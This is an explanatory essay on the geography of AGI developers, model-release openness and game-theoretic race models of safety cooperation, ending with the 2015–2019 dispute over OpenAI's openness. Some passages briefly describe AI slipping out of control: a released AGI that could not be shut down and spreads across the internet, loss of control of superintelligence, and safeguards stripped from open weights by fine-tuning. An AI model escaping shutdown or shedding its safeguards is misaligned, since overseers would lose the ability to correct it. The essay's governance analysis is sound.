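# Where AGI projects are based, what they release openly, and whether this helps or hinders cooperation on safety

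## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can reason across a wide range of domains, much as the human mind does. Companies, universities and small independent groups have set out to build it. Researchers who study the risks fear that an AGI with unsafe goals could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. They also fear that developers hurrying to be first will neglect the work that would prevent such a catastrophe. These fears have led to interest in safety cooperation, which means any arrangement by which developers or governments jointly reduce the danger of AI, from shared research to binding limits.

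How easily AGI developers can cooperate on safety may depend on who they are and where they work. In 2017 Seth Baum, in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, reported that almost all AGI projects were based in the United States or allied countries. He thought that this concentration, the many connections between projects, and their partial agreement on goals made cooperation on safety realistic. But many of the projects published their source code, which he saw as a difficulty because it lets anyone in the world take up the same work.

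AGI projects are few, close together, based in allied countries and linked to one another. Do these features help them cooperate on safety, and does open release add to any benefit or undo it?

### What counts as an AGI project

An AGI project is an organised effort to build AGI. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) illustrates the opposite of AGI, narrow AI, with Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could do almost nothing else. A general system is not necessarily a powerful one, since it could in principle reason about many things badly. The survey counted a project if it called itself an AGI project or did research towards AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence (AI that significantly exceeds human intelligence), and if it had shown some public activity within the previous three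 years. These projects included DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as university groups modelling human cognition and ventures with five staff or fewer.

Deep learning is the technique in which a many-layered neural network learns patterns from large amounts of data. Fitzgerald and colleagues included deep learning groups only if they explicitly aimed at AGI, which excluded most of them. There were too many to examine individually, and including them would mainly have shown that deep learning was a busy field. Researchers also disagreed about whether the technique could lead to AGI.

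That boundary fits the present poorly, because the most important projects today are companies that train large deep-learning models for general use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, uses the term "general-purpose AI" for systems that perform a variety of tasks, such as producing text and images or operating a computer. It estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which few universities can afford. According to United Nations University, industry produced over 90% of the notable models of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta as the best-resourced developers.

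A frontier developer is a company or institute whose models are at or near the highest capability of their time. How near they must be is a matter of judgement. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) used no formal criteria to choose companies for its dataset, and gave priority to those with models close to the frontier or with the most commercial weight. Whether any existing model amounts to AGI is also disputed, but the question of cooperation does not depend on the answer. Fitzgerald and colleagues included projects that never used the term AGI. They did so because the work could contribute to AGI, and frontier developers belong in the count for the same reason.

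### Four features that can come apart

To call AGI development "concentrated in the United States and its allies" is to make several claims at once.

The number and location of developers determine how many parties must agree and whose law applies to them. Having fewer developers does not always make cooperation easier. Fitzgerald and colleagues cite research on collective action in which small groups often cooperate well because close contact reduces free-riding and makes compliance easier to check, while large groups can do better when success depends on pooled resources. Their example is that a small group is better for keeping a secret and a large one for raising money. A developer's location can also be ambiguous, as with DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but is owned by Google, an American company. The number of developers can change too. Epoch AI estimates that the five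 best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so others had much of the hardware.

An allied country here means one with a formal security alliance with the United States. This definition is stricter than ordinary usage and excludes neutral Switzerland, home to two of the four largest projects in the 2020 survey. An alliance gives governments established channels for negotiating and sharing secrets, but it places no duty on companies, and two firms in allied countries may compete fiercely.

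Baum recorded links between developers through common personnel, common parent organisations and joint projects. Ben Goertzel, for instance, led both OpenCog and SingularityNET, two of the projects in the 2020 survey. Developers also have commercial links. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* notes that SpaceX, whose own AI unit is a frontier developer, rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. Such a tie gives rivals a reason to talk and perhaps some leverage over each other, but it does not commit them to anything on safety.

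What developers release is a separate matter because it concerns people outside the projects. If a company in California publishes a model for download, someone on another continent can run and modify it without joining a project or dealing with an American institution. This is why the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, summarising the 2020 survey, wrote that open-source code complicates the political geography of AGI research.

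### Degrees of release

Developers can release AI systems with varying degrees of openness. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to a system: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, access through the cloud or an application programming interface (API), downloadable, and fully open. When studying cooperation, it is useful to consider also what developers publish about their work, since rivals can learn from a paper without access to the model.

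| What the developer releases | Example | What outsiders receive | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | DeepMind's paper on Flamingo, a model that stayed private | A description of the method and results | No |
| Safety methods | OpenAI's account of how it retrained its gpt-oss models for harmful ends to test the danger | A procedure that others can repeat | No |
| Access through a service | Anthropic's Claude 4 | Answers to requests, but no copy of the model | Yes |
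| Code | OpenCog | Software to run and change | No |
| Open weights | DeepSeek's R1 | The trained model, to run and adapt | No |
| Full open source | OLMo, from the research institute AI2 | The trained model, the training code and information about the data | No |

Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, pointed out that a published method can be hard to reproduce because results depend on finely tuned settings and on the hardware. She therefore judged papers and data less dangerous to share than code. She also suggested that a developer might publish the code that defines what a system pursues but withhold the code that makes it good at pursuing it, so that outsiders could check the goal without being able to build the system. She distinguished these technical materials from strategic information, such as a developer's aims, forecasts and ethics board membership, which a company can disclose without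 releasing any technology.

The largest companies disclose less technical information than they used to. United Nations University reports that developers no longer disclose the training code, parameter count, dataset size or training time for several of the most resource-intensive systems, including releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

A *closed model* is one that outsiders can use only through the developer's own service, if at all. Some services are a single application, such as the image generator Midjourney. Others let customers' software send requests through an API, and a few also let customers fine-tune the model, or train it further for a particular purpose, while it stays on machines the developer controls.

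*Open weights* means that the developer lets anyone download the model's parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Users can then run the model privately and fine-tune it. The developer usually doesn't disclose how it made the model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, lists the missing items as the training code, the dataset and a full account of the dataset's composition. Without these, outsiders cannot replicate the training or trace a flaw to its origin.

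*Open source* loosely means that a system's code has been released. More strictly, it means that everything others need to study, change and rebuild the system has been released under a licence that permits free use. The best-known attempt to define the strict sense is the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. It requires developers to release the parameters, the software that processed the data and trained the model, and all the training data they may legally share. They need only describe in detail the data they cannot share, such as medical records. Some critics want all of the data released, since nobody can fully reproduce a model without it. The Initiative replies that this would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, and that its definition makes reproduction possible in principle without demanding it in every case.

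When volunteers tested the definition on existing models, OLMo and Pythia passed. Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components or had incompatible licences, though anyone could download their weights. The Open Source Initiative calls it "openwashing" when a company labels a system open-source but restricts its use through the licence. The surveys of AGI projects use a looser standard. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted a project as open-source if any of its AGI-related code was available for download, so a 2020 figure for "open-source projects" measures something different from a current figure for "open-source models".

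### What a developer can take back

Access through a service is the only form of release in the table that a developer can end. Researchers call the deliberate use of this power structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits the idea to Shevlane and explains it as offering capabilities through a controlled interface, so that the developer can enforce rules of use, monitor customers and revoke access. A fix made on the developer's servers also reaches every user at once. Customers who lose access still keep the text the model has already produced, and may have used it for distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities.

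A developer has no such control over weights it has released. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a real barrier to casual misuse, but a determined user can find a copy elsewhere. Users can also ignore later fixes and remove the safeguards with further training. Developers have similarly little control over released code. Krakovna warned that if someone released everything needed to run an AGI, it would be difficult to shut the program down or stop it spreading across the internet.

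A model's weights can also become permanently available without the developer choosing to publish them, because a thief who copied them could pass them on like any other file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, but judged that some developers' security might not withstand a sophisticated attacker.

### Three levels of cooperation

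Informal coordination between developers does not require government involvement. Companies can share safety research, warn each other of dangers or agree on what to publish. Krakovna proposed joint openness guidelines for the leading companies, but conceded that outsiders can hardly verify how much technical information a company really shares. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how each plans to manage the risks of more capable models. Others can compare and match these plans, though a company that writes its own plan is not yet cooperating.

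Public rules bind every developer in a jurisdiction, including those that would not have complied voluntarily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI risk management is still largely voluntary, though a few legal regimes are starting to make parts of it compulsory. Such rules are weakened by the possibility that dangerous work could move to a country that has none.

Agreements between states are meant to close that gap. They range from common technical standards to a treaty with inspections. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) says the aims of international governance include promoting shared norms, harmonising national rules, and creating frameworks to deter and respond to destabilising uses of AI. Open release gives states a separate reason to negotiate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international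 concern because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse them once the weights are released.

The four features matter differently at each level. Links between companies give them a way to coordinate informally but are of little use to a regulator, who cares more about how many developers fall under one law. Alliances matter when a rule has to apply across borders. Release affects cooperation at all three levels, and it can help or hinder it. A developer can keep its promises to rivals and obey its own government but still release a model to people who aren't bound by those promises or that law. Yet open weights also let independent researchers examine a model for flaws, and developers who can read each other's safety methods need to take less on trust.

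### The collective action problem

Cooperation is difficult even among developers who all want AI to be safe. They would all gain if everyone took the time to test their systems properly. But a developer that tests while its rivals do not may lose its lead, so each has a reason to cut safety work, and all may end up in a position that none of them wanted. Social scientists call this a collective action problem, in which the outcome depends on many actors and what benefits each can harm the group. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville 2021) contrasts it with easier cases, such as agreeing on a common technical platform, where individual and shared interests mostly coincide. The paper reviews three kinds of remedy, which are government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by the community concerned, and argues that no single one is likely to suffice. The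 temptation to cut safety work depends on how many developers compete, how close they are in capability, and how much worse each would rate a rival's success than its own. Formal models of an AI race quantify these factors.

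## Models of a race between AI projects, from 2013

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group in Oxford, presented the first formal model of a race to build AGI. The paper analyses how much care competing teams would take if each expected the first AGI to be extremely powerful. The journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Later models have mostly kept its basic trade-off, in which precautions slow a team down, and changed other assumptions.

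### How the 2013 model works

In the model, *n* teams compete to build AGI first. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. For example, a team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.5 scores 0.3 and beats a team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.4, which scores 0.2.

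The winner's AGI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, whoever causes it, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an *e* of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

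The size of µ determines how much recklessness improves a team's chance of winning. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 point to a team's score. If µ is 10, that is rarely enough for a weak team to overtake a stronger one. If µ is close to 0, capability hardly matters and the most reckless team wins, so in equilibrium no team takes any precautions.

Equilibrium here means a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach one gradually, as each reduces its safety precautions a little, sees the others do the same, and reduces them again.

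### What the teams know about each other

The answer depends on what the teams know, and the paper works through three cases.

In the no-information case, teams don't know even their own capability, much as researchers in 2013 knew their budgets and staff but not how hard AGI was or which route led there. All teams then choose the same level of safety, *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting an equally careful rival win, so its expected gain is ε*se*/µ. Its expected loss from the added risk of disaster is ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*), and when µ is at least *en* the teams take full precautions.

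In the private-information case, each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not the others'. It chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams therefore take more risk, and a disaster is most likely when every team is weak, because the winner will then have taken few precautions.

In the public-information case, every team knows every team's capabilities, and the danger comes from a second team close behind the leader. If the leader is ahead by Δ and has safety *s*, the second team must drop its own safety just below *s* − Δ to overtake. Its AGI then works with probability at most *s* − Δ, which is also the limit on its expected payoff. If it holds back, the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the second team's payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking pays only if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader takes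 as much care as it can without giving the second team a reason to overtake, so it sets its safety to the smaller of 1 and Δ/*e*.

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and accepts a 60% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.6 instead, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.4, and its expected payoff would be higher than the 0.3 it would get from holding back. Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule for the leader. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, derive it as the limiting case of a broader model.

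The best-known finding of the 2013 paper is that information can be dangerous. Teams are never worse off when nobody knows anyone's capability, and at maximum enmity private knowledge is safer than public knowledge. According to the abstract, danger increases the more teams know, but the body of the paper qualifies this. For two teams with enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, the paper's formulas give a disaster risk of 0% with no information, 56% with private information and 42% with public information, so public information is safer than private here. When µ is 3, private information is safer, with a risk of 8% compared with 16% for public. With private information the risk comes from weak winners, and with public information it comes from close seconds. As µ grows, weak winners become rare faster than close seconds, because a winner is weak only if all the teams are.

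### A worked example

Averaging the leader's safety over all the leads that chance could produce gives the expected safety of the winner with public information. For *e* no greater than µ it is:

µ / (*e*(*n* + 1)) × [1 − (1 − *e*/µ)ⁿ⁺¹]

The first part is the average lead, µ/(*n* + 1), divided by enmity, *e*. The bracket corrects for races in which the lead exceeds *e* and safety is capped at 1. Subtracting the whole expression from 1 gives the paper's formula for the risk of disaster. The paper presents its results as curves, so the percentages in this table are calculated from its formula rather than reported in it.

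| Case | Teams (*n*) | Spread of capability (µ) | Enmity (*e*) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 42% |
| More teams | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 67% |
| Smaller leads | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 67% |
| Smaller leads, less enmity | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 19% |
| Smaller leads, more teams | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 83% |
| All three changes | 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 39% |

Going from two teams to five cuts the average lead from a third to a sixth, and so does halving µ with two teams. Bostrom later argued that openness narrows leads, so open code might have a similar effect, but only if it helped the weaker teams more. If published code raised every team's capability by the same amount, the leads and the risk would stay the same.

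Less enmity makes the race much safer. Close ties between developers might lower enmity to 0.1, and at that level two teams with small leads are safer than two teams with large leads and enmity of 0.5. So close-knit developers could publish their code and still be safer overall, provided that nobody else joins the race. The last row shows how much of that benefit three extra teams would remove, even if they were as friendly as the original pair.

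Newcomers might well be less friendly. The 2013 model gives every team the same enmity, but one can apply its reasoning to each rival separately. The leader's safety then cannot exceed the smallest value of lead divided by enmity among its rivals. A friendly second team, 0.05 behind with enmity of 0.1, would allow the leader safety of 0.5, but a hostile third team, 0.15 behind with enmity of 0.5, would lower the limit to 0.3. Good relations among the leading projects therefore do little for safety if open code has brought an unfriendly outsider close behind them.

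The model is better at showing whether each change raises or lowers the risk of disaster than at forecasting the percentages, because nobody knows how to measure µ or *e* for real developers. Armstrong and colleagues use it to recommend encouraging teams to merge and reducing enmity through trust, shared technology, joint projects or common aims.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, the race happens once and each team makes one choice, so no team can later reward a careful rival or punish a reckless one. There is also no authority to enforce a promise. Armstrong and colleagues mention that agreements might move teams away from the equilibrium, but they don't model what would make teams keep one.

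The model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that the disaster is total and harms everyone. Real accidents can be smaller and may mostly harm whoever causes them, and several developers can release risky systems before anyone has won. Emery-Xu and colleagues model this last possibility by letting the loser's safety affect the outcome too. Safety falls, because each side now bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness. When enmity is 0.5 and the winner's and loser's safety count equally, their formula for the case without information gives a quarter less safety than when only the winner's counts, provided the teams were already taking less than full precautions.

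Precautions always slow a team down in the model, but in practice some safety work also makes a product better. A system that follows instructions reliably is less dangerous and easier to sell, and a company known for accidents may lose customers. Competition can encourage teams to be careful when safety and performance improve together.

The players are teams that differ only in capability, whereas states have other concerns and powers. Emery-Xu and colleagues model states and assume that a disaster matters more to democracies than to autocracies. In their model, a democracy takes fewer precautions against an autocracy than against another democracy because it expects the autocracy to cut corners. They also suppose that the United States would have taken fewer risks over the atomic bomb if its rival had been Britain rather than Germany. On that view, enmity should be lower when all the leading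 projects are in allied countries, though the reasoning is about governments rather than companies.

### When the laggard is more dangerous than the tie

In the 2013 model, a small lead is always worse than a large one when capabilities are public. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), found that whether a small lead is worse depends on the player that is behind. In their model, two states advance by chance through three levels of knowledge about a technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the most powerful version makes both winning and a disaster more likely. At the third level the technology is perfectly safe, so a state has a reason to wait.

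A state that has fallen behind may not expect to reach the third level first. If enmity is high and its existing technology has a decent chance of winning, it deploys at once, at the limit of what it understands. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understands better, which would lower the risk. In this case, a tie is therefore safer than a gap. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard has little chance of winning even by cutting corners, it waits, and *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that the danger rises only when it catches up. Higher enmity never reduces the risk in the model.

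This means openness can have two opposite effects, both of which Stafford and colleagues discuss. It may make two hostile and capable rivals more careful if it brings them level. But it can also give a trailing state that had no hope of winning just enough capability to gamble, which could raise the risk dramatically. They suspect that additional competitors would increase the risk further, since a state tied for the lead with several others has less hope of winning by being patient. A state with a temporary advantage would also be tempted to use it before the secret got out.

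In the same model, sharing safety knowledge can increase the total risk. In one example, with enmity of 0.3, deploying the most powerful version of the technology causes a disaster with a given probability. If that probability is below about 17%, both states always deploy it. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard waits, and above 20% the leader waits as well. A safety advance that lowers the probability from 21% to 16% makes each deployment less dangerous, but it leads both states to deploy when they would otherwise have waited, so the total risk rises. Economists call this risk compensation. Once the technology is safe enough that both states deploy it anyway, any further safety improvement reduces the risk.

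This problem is more likely between states with less enmity, because bitter rivals already take the worst risks, so safety research can encourage fewer new ones. Friendlier rivals start from a safer position, but a safety advance must be larger before it does them more good than harm. Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes delay sharing a small advance until it is a substantial one, or work on making the less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead. Their figures are for the least dangerous equilibrium, so rivals who failed to coordinate on it could do worse.

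The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, built a related model into its *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, which lets users vary the cost of precautions. Its opening example is a safety breakthrough that everyone knows about and that works on many but not all AI systems. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical safety research alone may not be enough, and that how people deploy and govern the research also matters. Developers who publish safety methods but keep their models closed therefore have a reason to ask what a rival will do with a method, but they have reason for caution only where the method makes it tempting to release an otherwise unusable system.

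### Information when luck matters

The score in the 2013 model decides the race with certainty, so even a tiny advantage wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose paper Emery-Xu and colleagues published in final form in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2024, add luck. Each side's performance is still its capability minus its safety, *k*, but the first state now wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)]

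The number *m* measures decisiveness, or how reliably the better-performing team wins. At *m* = 0 each team is equally likely to win, and as *m* grows the race approaches the 2013 rule. A team with a performance advantage of 0.2 wins about 73% of the time if *m* is 5 and about 98% if *m* is 20.

Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because skimping on safety is more likely to change the result. When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut safety sharply if they find they are close. The second effect outweighs the first only when the race is highly decisive. In the main example, with µ of 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information until *m* reaches 6. As in the 2013 model, having no information about capability is never less safe than having private information.

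The paper's example of dangerous ignorance comes from the history of missiles. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, an impression that Khrushchev encouraged, and the United States quickly built its own. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and discovered that the Soviets had 4. The paper's example of dangerous knowledge is the space race. After the launch of Sputnik, the United States realised that it was a close second and hurried a programme to which it had previously given little priority. These cases were chosen to illustrate the mechanism, so they do not test it.

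In this model, it is better for rivals to see one another's progress if AGI research is still uncertain, with several possible routes and a large role for luck. Secrecy is better only when the remaining steps are well understood and the rivals are close. However, an open release gives rivals the capability as well as information about it, so it may also shrink the developer's lead. Publishing test results for a closed model gives rivals the information without the system.

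### Agreements that enforce themselves

Repeated contact lets rivals make a bargain that neither wants to break. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the leader shares some of its discoveries, and in return the laggard stops pursuing one kind of dangerous technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power under a treaty in which they promise not to build nuclear weapons. About 40 countries could build such weapons and only 9 have done so, though Stafford and Trager acknowledge other causes, such as protection by allies.

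Sharing knowledge works better than paying the laggard to stay out of the race. A leader can stop paying once it is too far ahead for the laggard to threaten it, so a laggard that foresees this refuses the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its word. This arrangement works even if neither side can inspect the other perfectly.

The size of the lead matters here too, but in a different way from the 2013 model. When small advances in AI bring little benefit, the leader can persuade a laggard to stay out of the race if the laggard is far enough behind. When small advances are valuable and the prize for coming first is large, the laggard has to be close enough to force the leader to bargain. *The IAEA Solution* finds that, with high rewards for being first, the gap must be neither too large nor too small. Open release would weaken this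 kind of agreement, because a leader that has already published its discoveries cannot offer them in exchange for restraint.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that companies can sometimes restrain themselves without any exchange. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop their technology, from a pause to full speed. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and institutions, rises steadily but more slowly than the firms can advance. Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows as that firm moves further above the threshold.

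The firms may race at full speed forever, or they may pace themselves. Under pacing, both pause when they are level and not too far above the threshold. If one gets ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader eventually stops and waits, so a firm that races when it should pause gains only a temporary lead. The outcome depends on the level of danger. Racing is an equilibrium when the danger is low, but lasting joint restraint is not, while at high danger pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, either can happen, so two otherwise identical industries could behave very differently depending on what each firm expects of the other.

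In the paper, firms starting at the safety threshold do better by pacing together than by racing together if the effective hazard (the constant rate of disaster that would give racing the value it actually has) is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β). Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both firms advance together at that speed. If profits would grow by 10% a year and safety moves at half speed, the effective hazard must be at least 5% a year. Faster safety progress or a smaller reward for advancing lowers this minimum. Firms that care more about future profits are also more likely to hold back. But racing remains possible even when safety progress is nearly as fast as development.

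In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy is harmful because a firm that can develop its technology unnoticed for some time can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes abandoning restraint more attractive. In the 2013 model, ignorance was safest because teams could use information only to cut corners. In a continuing race, a firm can also use information to match its rival's restraint. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about profit, so firms that also worried about harm to the public would find pacing easier. They study only two firms, and a third with little to lose, perhaps one building on openly released models, could change the result.

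Fudenberg and Koh list several analyses of AI competition that develop no formal model, including a 2019 paper by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield on cooperation between AI companies.

### Regulation, imitation and fees

Whether governments need to intervene depends partly on who suffers when something goes wrong. Han and colleagues (2020) used an evolutionary model, in which successful behaviour spreads through the population of developers without any of them calculating their best move. Stafford and Trager say this approach assumes that a process like natural selection can weed out unsafe developers. That is plausible if a reckless company mainly ruins itself, but not if a disaster harms everyone, because careful developers then gain nothing from having been careful. A case for light regulation based on evolutionary models therefore applies better to faulty products than to a shared catastrophe.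 Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Naudé and Dimitri in which government purchasing and taxes on development encourage cooperation and lower the risk when a single government has authority over the race.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game by Domingos and Han that illustrates these incentives. In each round, two companies choose between safe development, which advances them by 1 step, and unsafe development, which advances them by 1.5. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts 9 rounds on average. Unsafe development always earns more in the round itself, but when the race ends, a company that has often chosen it may lose everything it has earned, including its share of the prize. Its rival loses nothing from that failure, unlike the teams in the 2013 model.

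People playing a race game of this kind behave roughly as the theory of the frustrated laggard predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. An evolutionary model with a few simple conditional strategies reproduced the pattern. The experiment suggests that people take risks because a rival's position makes them worth taking, and not only because they underestimate them. Volunteers in a game risk far less than a company or a state does, so the result is better evidence that falling behind encourages unsafe development than of how strong the effect is.

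*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) instead proposes charging developers for the danger they create. It models any number of developers deciding when to deploy. The longer a developer spends on safety research first, the more likely its system is to be safe. The first to deploy pays an investment cost *I* and keeps most of the value *V*, while a share *S* goes to the follower. Both suffer the same damage if the system fails. Going first becomes better than following when *V* reaches *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π], where π is the chance that the system is safe. This threshold does not depend on the size of the damage. A disaster would hurt a developer just as much if its rival caused it, so fear of the damage gives it no reason to let the rival go first.

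The share *S* does affect the timing, because the value needed to make going first worthwhile grows without limit as *S* approaches a half. Sharing the benefits widely therefore slows the rush, much as low enmity does in the 2013 model. Cooperation does not always have this effect. If companies cooperate in ways that bring deployment forward, expected damage increases unless a fee makes them pay for it. This applies to commercial links between frontier developers, such as shared data centres, which may reduce hostility but can also help everyone move faster.

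### States that choose whether to race

Models of rivalry between states often start from the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player collective action problem in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes this approach. In its model, each country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, and alignment work (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) slows capability growth. Both countries then do the minimum amount of alignment work. This result follows almost directly from how the model defines security, because a catastrophe doesn't reduce it.

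*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes catastrophe as an outcome that can be worse than losing. Two states choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, and racing is assumed to carry a 15% risk of catastrophe. Their choices depend on the gap in capability between them, the winner's advantage over the loser, the harm from losing control of the AI, and how certain they are that success is possible. If the harm from catastrophe is great enough, each state pauses whatever the other does. If it is small compared with the fear of losing, both race, and this is most likely when their capabilities are nearly equal. In some other cases, each would pause if it trusted the other to do so. In others, the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

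A joint pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller, which agrees with the 2013 finding on enmity. Some uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also helps, because neither side can then count on winning a race. Diplomacy can contribute most in the range where the outcome depends on trust, since both sides already prefer the pause and need only a reason to believe each other.

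The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in 2025. The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys of researchers who disagree widely. Roussel and colleagues say they limit the model to two states because computing infrastructure and talent are so concentrated. The model therefore leaves out the case in which other countries use openly released models to join the race.

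## The dispute over open development, 2015 to 2019

In December 2015 a group of researchers and investors founded OpenAI, a non-profit research company. Its backers committed $1 billion, though it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the first few years. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) said it wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It planned to encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and to share any patents with the world. Over the next four years, people who thought AGI could be catastrophic disagreed about whether this kind of openness made a catastrophe more or less likely.

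### The case for wide access

OpenAI's co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, explained their case for openness in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which Scott Alexander excerpted in the Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). They feared that an organisation such as Google would have sole control of an AI far more capable than any person. Musk thought that many AIs would probably be better than a few. When Levy asked whether open release would also help a "Dr. Evil", Musk replied that the founders had debated this quite a bit. Altman answered that most people are good and together they contain the bad ones, so a large number of AIs would stop the occasional bad actor. He thought a single very powerful AI would be more dangerous if it malfunctioned or fell into the wrong hands, because nothing could counteract it.

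Musk still held this view after he left OpenAI. In July 2023, when he was launching his AI company xAI, Fortune (2023) quoted him warning against "a unipolar world where one company dominates in AI".

Ben Goertzel, whose OpenCog project published its code, also favoured open-source AGI to protect against corporate control. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, was more concerned with secrecy. He had backed a petition that called for open-source AI and for openness about how AI works and what people use it for. He wanted to turn public opinion overwhelmingly against secret, large-scale AI projects.

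### Alexander's careless developer

Alexander published his reply six days after OpenAI's announcement. He thought Musk and Altman were worrying about the wrong danger, because asking who would use a superhuman AI assumed that somebody could control one.

Alexander described a race between Dr. Good, who understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and tests his own for as long as necessary, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped that the race would be unfair, because the best researchers would recognise the danger and join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes his results, Dr. Amoral can run the design while Dr. Good is still testing it, and the most careless developer in the world sets the pace for everyone.

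In the 2013 race model, teams cut corners because of their position in the race, so changing their incentives can make them more careful. Dr. Amoral, by contrast, is careless by nature, so the only protection against him is for Dr. Good to have a long enough lead to finish testing.

The argument depends on how fast AI advances and how hard it is to control. Alexander agreed that OpenAI's plan made most sense if progress was slow, because many developers would then have roughly equal AIs and time to adjust them until they worked well. He worried about a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from far below human ability to far above it within, say, a month. He argued that evolution had made a similar jump, taking about 20 million years to get from cows with horns to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to reach nuclear weapons. If AI did the same, tests on the weaker system might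 reveal little about the stronger one, and there would hardly be time for everyone to get an AI of their own.

Alexander also thought monopoly was less dangerous than the founders believed. Microsoft had once seemed unassailable, but competitors overtook it, and governments can break up companies that grow too powerful. The owner of an AI could overpower a government only if the AI improved too fast for the government to react. In such a "hard takeoff", publishing the research would be reckless. This argument is weaker if the company has a government's support, since no regulator would then step in.

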